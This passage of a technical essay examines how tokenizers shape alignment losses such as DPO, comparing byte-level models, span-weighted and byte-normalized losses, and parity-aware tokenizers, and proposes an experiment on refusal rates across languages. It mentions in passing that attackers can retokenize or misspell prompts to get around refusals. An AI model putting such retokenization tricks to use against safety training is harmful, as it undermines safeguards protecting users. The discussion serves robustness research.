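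Preference training could move these boundaries too, perhaps giving more computation to words that decide whether an answer is a refusal. Nobody seems to have tried this. In Dauncey and Wattenhofer's runs, the boundaries settled after about a tenth of pretraining, so a short round of alignment training might barely change them. If the boundaries did move, the model being trained with DPO and its reference model could divide the same answer differently, but the loss would still compare their probabilities for the same bytes.

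### Are byte-level models safer?

No published study seems to have measured how often a byte-level model refuses harmful requests. The main tests of Bolmo and of the 27-billion-parameter conversion cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, spelling and following instructions. Retokenization attacks are impossible on a plain byte-level model, but it is unknown whether such a model refuses more reliably in other ways.

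Researchers have tested these models on altered text, usually versions of HellaSwag with random capitals, repeated letters or missing letters. Hwang and colleagues report that H-Net, without any special training data, is "dramatically more robust" than a token-based model. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) also reports a large advantage over a token-based model, with average accuracies of 30.8% for an H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters and 31.6% for an improved version. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), another byte-level design averaged 29.0%, against 27.7% for a Transformer. Guessing gives 25% on this test, so small byte-level models still do poorly on altered text, even where they beat the alternatives.

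Spelling tests also suggest that byte-level input alone isn't enough. Bolmo scored 75.1% on two tests of handling characters within words, compared with 56.0% for Olmo 3. But Bolmo's training data included spelling exercises, and Olmo 3 reached 71.0% after further training on the same data. Three byte-level models trained without those exercises scored below 50%. A byte-level model might likewise need misspelled harmful requests in its safety training to refuse them reliably.

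## What would a tokenization-invariant objective require?

Byte-level models avoid many of these problems, but most developers still use ordinary tokenizers. They can choose a training objective that depends less on the tokenizer, and there are four things they might want from it. From roughly the easiest to the hardest, they are:

1. The same value: if two models give every text the same probability, the loss is the same for both.
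2. The same optimum: with unlimited data, training leads both models to the same probabilities over texts.
3. The same behaviour: a model responds in the same way to every tokenization of a prompt.
4. The same step: one training step changes both models' probabilities over texts in the same way.

Summed cross-entropy gives the same value for models with different tokenizers as long as nearly all the probability is on canonical sequences. It also has the same optimum if the models can represent the same distributions over texts.

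Dividing each answer's loss by its own token count loses both properties. Suppose people answer a request with one of two texts, each half the time, and the texts take 100 and 230 tokens. If the model gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂, the average loss is

−(0.5 ÷ 100) log p₁ − (0.5 ÷ 230) log p₂,

which is lowest when p₁ is 2.3 times p₂. The best possible model therefore gives the first text 70% and the second 30%, however much data it trains on. With a tokenizer that cuts both texts into the same number of tokens, the best model gives each 50%.

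The DPO loss has the same value under both tokenizers, but its optimum also depends on the reference model. Two models pretrained with different tokenizers will have somewhat different references, so they will still differ somewhat after training, even if they learn the same preferences perfectly.

A model needs extra training to behave the same way on every tokenization of a prompt. Consistency training comes close to achieving this, but the model loses some accuracy on other tasks. The training may also need prompts in many languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares models' outputs on canonical, random and character-by-character tokenizations of the same text, and finds that robustness varies by language.

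Getting the same step from different tokenizations is the hardest requirement to meet. Dong and Qin's theorem rules it out for ordinary gradient steps in a tabular model, however the tokens are weighted. Natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the predictions rather than the parameters, does produce the same step in their setting. In the example with four texts, a small step of size η on *ab* multiplies every text's probability by 1 − η and then adds η to that of *ab*, in both the whole-text model and the letter model, apart from errors of order η². But the method requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so developers could only approximate it for a large network. Two networks with different tokenizers also can't make exactly the same changes to their predictions, so even the exact method wouldn't make them agree completely.

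### Summing over every tokenization

The most direct way to make a loss depend only on text is to compute it from the string's probability, summed over all its tokenizations. Even a text as short as the abstract of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations in Llama 2's vocabulary.

That paper proves that computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. It represents each choice of values as a choice of tokens for a string, and constructs a language model for which the string's total probability determines how many choices make the formula true. A fast way to compute the sum would therefore also count those choices quickly.

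The sum is hard to compute because a language model's prediction depends on all the earlier tokens, so a program has to track each partial tokenization separately. If each token depended only on the one before it, the program could merge all the partial tokenizations that reach the same place in the text with the same last token. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't rule out good estimates for ordinary text.

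Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, estimate the non-canonical part of the sum as follows:

1. List every sequence that differs from the canonical one by a single token split in two.
2. Draw more tokenizations at random from those below a chosen length, never drawing the same one twice.
3. Run the model on each sequence to get its probability, and add up the results.

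Because the program never counts a sequence twice, its total can't exceed the true sum, and more samples can only bring it closer. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, this method was 1.4 to 36.5 times as fast as importance sampling with the same number of samples, because scoring a sequence takes less time than generating one. Importance sampling's estimates were too low in 52% to 83% of cases, falling below the program's lower bound.

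Choosing the answer with the most probable canonical sequence still usually gave the best accuracy. On one set of science questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 93.4% this way and 81.1% with Pohl and colleagues' estimate. The estimate leaves out the canonical sequence, which normally holds most of the probability, so this isn't a fair test of the full sum. Adding the canonical sequence back should give nearly the same ranking as using it alone.

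Training with such estimates would take much more compute. Pohl and colleagues scored 1,000 tokenizations per answer, while ordinary training scores one. The guarantee also wouldn't hold for DPO, because the ratio of two underestimates can be too high or too low.

The canonical sequence is normally a good enough substitute, but it can fail badly on rare words. For the string "Hypnopaturist", *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* found that the canonical tokenization, Hyp / nop / atu / rist, had 0.04% of the string's probability, while Hyp / no / patu / rist had 99.5%. The canonical log-probability is therefore 7.8 nats lower than the string's. DPO cancels this error only if training leaves the canonical tokenization's share unchanged. If training raised that share to 0.4%, the canonical log-ratio would rise by 2.3 nats, even if the string had become no more probable.

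A solution that needs less computation is to use the rescaled model of Vieira and colleagues, which gives probability only to canonical token sequences. Both answers in a DPO pair follow the same prompt, so the rescaling divides their probabilities by the same total, which cancels. Ordinary DPO on canonical sequences is therefore exact for the rescaled model. However, developers would also have to sample from this model, and blocking non-canonical tokens one step at a time gives slightly different probabilities.

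### A preference loss on spans of text

Developers can also accept the canonical approximation and remove the other ways in which tokens enter the loss. Every weight, mask, position rule and divisor then has to refer to the text. For example, a version of the length-normalized DPO in *Limite 1B* with weights on spans and a byte count b(y) would be

r(q, y) = (1 ÷ b(y)) Σ Wₖ log [P(sₖ | q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁) ÷ P_ref(sₖ | q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)],

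loss = −log σ( β [r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻)] ).

Suppose the chosen answer is "The capital is Canberra." and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney." An annotator gives each city name, including the space before it, a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1. Training so far has changed the log-probability of "The capital is" by +0.1, of "Canberra" by +0.2 and of "Sydney" by −0.1, and has not changed that of the full stop. The weighted sums are 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.7 for the chosen answer and 0.1 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.2 for the rejected one.

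Tokenizer A keeps each city's name as one token, while tokenizer B splits "Canberra" into four. The table compares dividing by the number of tokens, using *Limite 1B*'s β of 5, with dividing by the number of bytes. The byte version multiplies β by 4.5, to 22.5, because an English token is about 4.5 bytes long.

| | Tokens, tokenizer A | Tokens, tokenizer B | Bytes, either tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
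| Length of chosen answer | 5 | 8 | 24 |
| Length of rejected answer | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Score of chosen answer | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.029 |
| Score of rejected answer | −0.040 | −0.040 | −0.009 |
| Loss | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Effect of "Canberra" on β × margin | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Effect of "Sydney" on β × margin | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The last two rows show how much β times the margin changes when the city's log-probability changes by one in the helpful direction. With tokenizer B, dividing by tokens pushes "Sydney" down 1.6 times as hard as it pushes "Canberra" up, only because of the spelling of "Canberra". Dividing by bytes makes the two pushes nearly equal under both tokenizers.

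The new loss has value invariance if no token crosses the edge of a span. Including the space before a word usually ensures this in English. If a token does cross an edge, a program could use byte-level probabilities to divide it, though this would take some extra computation.

Nguyen and colleagues already train with a weighted sum over spans in their cross-tokenizer method, so the software isn't exotic. Using words or annotated phrases as the spans would remove the method's dependence on a particular pair of tokenizers. Developers could change other token-based rules in the same way:

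| Rule based on tokens | Rule based on text |
|---|---|
| Extra weight for improbable tokens | Extra weight for improbable words |
| Strict limit on changes to the first five tokens | Strict limit on changes to the first sentence |
| Clip each token's probability ratio | Clip each word's probability ratio |
| KL limit per token | KL limit per byte or per answer |
| Divide by the tokens in a micro-batch | Divide by the bytes in a micro-batch |

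For example, with a limit of 1.2 on each word's ratio, GRPO would stop raising the probability of a word in a good answer once it reached 1.2 times its earlier value, whether the word was one token or four. Languages without spaces would need another rule for finding words, but any fixed rule that uses only the text would work.

### What should the loss divide by?

Researchers usually compare models with different tokenizers by bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes. Many papers call this measure tokenizer-agnostic. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that this is true only in a limited sense. They write it as

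bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token.

An untrained model with a vocabulary of V tokens gives each token about the same probability, so it needs log₂ V bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises the bits per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but the two changes don't cancel. For untrained models, bits per byte is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Byte-pair encoding gives common strings their own tokens, which makes those strings more probable before the model has learned anything.

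A rival measure, the unigram-normalized loss, subtracts the loss of a simple model based only on token frequencies from the language model's loss. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.989 between this measure and bits per character, but it pooled models of very different sizes, and larger models do better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the differences between sizes, the correlation fell to 0.057. Bits per character was always best at the largest vocabulary tested, with 96,256 entries, while the unigram-normalized loss was best somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

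They prove that such disagreements are unavoidable, because no measure can have all of these properties:

- Only the true distribution of texts gets the best expected score.
- Models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

Two untrained models with different tokenizers usually give texts different probabilities. A measure that depends only on the probabilities of texts and always distinguishes the truth from other predictions can't score these two models equally. Bits per byte scores them differently, while the unigram-normalized loss scores them equally but gives different scores to identical predictions.

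A training loss should give the same predictions the same score however the text is tokenized, a property called value invariance. Normalizing by bytes, characters or words provides it, because all three are counts of the text itself. The initial advantage that some tokenizers give matters less in DPO than in a comparison of models, because DPO measures each model against its own reference.

The choice between bytes, characters and words depends on what the division is meant to correct. If the aim is only to stop a model from favouring long answers, bytes and characters should work about equally well within one language. Across languages, the two set different effective values of β, as in the earlier example of English and Hindi refusals.

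One possible correction is the byte premium, which measures how many bytes a language needs for the same content compared with a reference language. Arnett and colleagues use it to collect training sets with similar amounts of information, so a language with a premium above 1 gets a larger training set in bytes. A preference loss could also divide each byte count by the premium. Dividing the Hindi refusal's 71 bytes by a premium of 3 gives about 24, the same as the English refusal. This keeps value invariance because the premium doesn't depend on the tokenizer. However, a developer would need a rule for answers that mix languages.

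The choice of divisor may matter little when all the text is similar. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) trained a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters on English web pages and averaged its loss over subword tokens instead of bytes. This barely changed the result, which is unsurprising because the number of bytes per token varies little between long stretches of English. It varies much more between the two short answers in a preference pair, or between languages.

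### Can a fairer tokenizer solve the problem?

Developers can also leave the loss alone and make the tokenizer treat languages more equally. Foroutan and colleagues do this with parity-aware byte-pair encoding. Instead of taking the most frequent pair in the whole corpus, the algorithm picks each merge as follows:

1. Encode a small set of sentences that exist in every language, using the merges chosen so far.
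2. Find the language that needs the most tokens for these sentences.
3. Find the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in that language's part of the corpus.
4. Merge the pair everywhere, in all languages, and repeat.

Once the merge list is complete, encoding works as usual. One variant uses the ordinary rule for the first half of the merges. Another keeps the algorithm from choosing the same language too often, which can happen when further merges no longer help that language.

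Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens and approaches 1 when the differences are extreme. For 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000, the coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, while overall compression stayed about the same. They also trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages. Average scores rose in 14 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the margin of error. These models used the variants that start with ordinary merges, which had Gini coefficients of 0.015 to 0.019 in the main comparison, so this experiment did not test the most equal tokenizer.

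More equal token counts don't guarantee a better model of a language. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained models with 54 tokenizers on the same mixture of 31 languages. The choice of tokenizer mattered more for languages with less training data, and leaving a language out of the tokenizer's corpus made the model worse at predicting it. But giving languages with little training data a larger share of that corpus also made the model worse at predicting them, especially when the model trained on repeated text. This may be because a language with little data and many tokens of its own provides few examples of each token.

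Parity would reduce the harm that token-averaged losses do across languages, because equivalent answers would have similar token counts on average, but it doesn't meet any of the four requirements. The loss would still change with the tokenizer, and an attacker could still retokenize a prompt. Individual words could also still differ in token count. "Cannot" could be one token in English and three in Somali even if whole sentences took the same number. And a developer would have to pretrain a new model or replace an existing model's tokenizer, while changing the divisor in a loss takes a few lines of code.

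### Is invariance a good goal?

One objection to a tokenization-invariant objective is that tokens are useful units, so a model should learn differently from different tokens. Gigant and colleagues found some support for this. Their byte-level model predicted text better when it was given the positions where tokens began, and some of the advantage remained after they removed that information. The model also benefited from processing about four times as much text with the same computation.

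These benefits come from what the network reads and how much text it processes, not from the units in the loss. In the same study, averaging the loss over tokens made almost no difference, and predicting whole tokens instead of bytes made the model worse. A developer can therefore keep tokens as inputs and still define the loss on text. The objection is stronger against requiring the same training step under different tokenizations, because a bias towards certain token boundaries helps by changing how the model learns. That requirement is probably not worth pursuing, even if it were easy to meet.

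Dong and Qin found that re-encoding sampled answers with the same tokenizer changed at most 0.08% of the tokens, and keeping the original tokens avoids even that. One could object on this basis that the problem is small in practice, but their audit doesn't measure what happens when a loss gives half as much weight to a change in an answer because the tokenizer splits the answer's language into twice as many tokens.

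With enough data, differences between tokenizers could disappear under summed cross-entropy, whose optimum doesn't depend on the tokenizer. They won't disappear when the loss divides each answer by its own token count, because more data brings the model closer to the wrong 70–30 split. Alignment datasets are also small, and the languages where Meister and colleagues found the largest effects are those with the least data.

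Value invariance and a shared optimum are therefore worth having, since for many losses they require little more than changing the divisor. Consistent behaviour on retokenized prompts is worth the extra effort when attackers can choose the tokens.

### A test with two tokenizers

No published experiment seems to have measured how much tokenization changes what alignment training teaches when everything else stays the same. The following design would do so:

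1. Train two tokenizers with the same vocabulary size on the same corpus, one with ordinary byte-pair encoding and one with the parity-aware version.
2. Pretrain a model of the same size with each, on the same documents in the same order. Repeat this with several random seeds.
3. Fine-tune all the models on the same instructions.
4. Train copies of each on the same preference pairs with DPO, with length-normalized DPO divided by tokens, and with the same loss divided by bytes. Choose β so that the two normalized losses are equally strong in English.

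Starting with the models that Meister and colleagues have released would save compute, although those models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, not equal amounts of text. Half of the runs should use only English preference pairs and half should use pairs in several languages, because a divisor can affect languages unequally only if they are in the data.

Preference accuracy would be the share of new answer pairs in which training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by more than the rejected one's. Researchers should compute this from each answer's total log-probability rather than its per-token average.

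Refusal rates need a separate test in each language, using both harmful requests and similar harmless ones, with unclear answers counted separately. A better score on fixed text doesn't ensure better behaviour. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with results on four benchmarks across models with different tokenizers, and the correlations ranged only from −0.30 to +0.02. This is partly because the probability of one exact answer also depends on its wording, while a refusal counts however the model phrases it.

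The distance between updates is harder to measure, because researchers can't subtract the parameters of models with different vocabularies. They could instead choose a fixed set of texts, including refusals in each language, and record how much one training step changes each text's log-probability. They could then compute the distance c that Dong and Qin used from these changes instead of the parameter changes.

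To measure how much the tokenizer adds, one could divide the average c for models with different tokenizers by the average c for models that differ only in their random seed. A ratio near 1 would mean that the tokenizer matters no more than the seed.

| Difference in refusals between the tokenizers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Appears only when the loss divides by tokens | The divisor |
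| Is about the same with all three losses, and absent before preference training | The updates themselves |
| Is already there before preference training and doesn't grow | How well each model reads and writes the language |
| Is no larger than between random seeds | Tokenization has little effect in this setting |

With 500 harmful requests per language, the difference between two refusal rates near 50% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. 500 requests would be enough to detect gaps like the 40 to 93 points between English and Somali, but detecting a subtle effect of the divisor would require more requests or more seeds.
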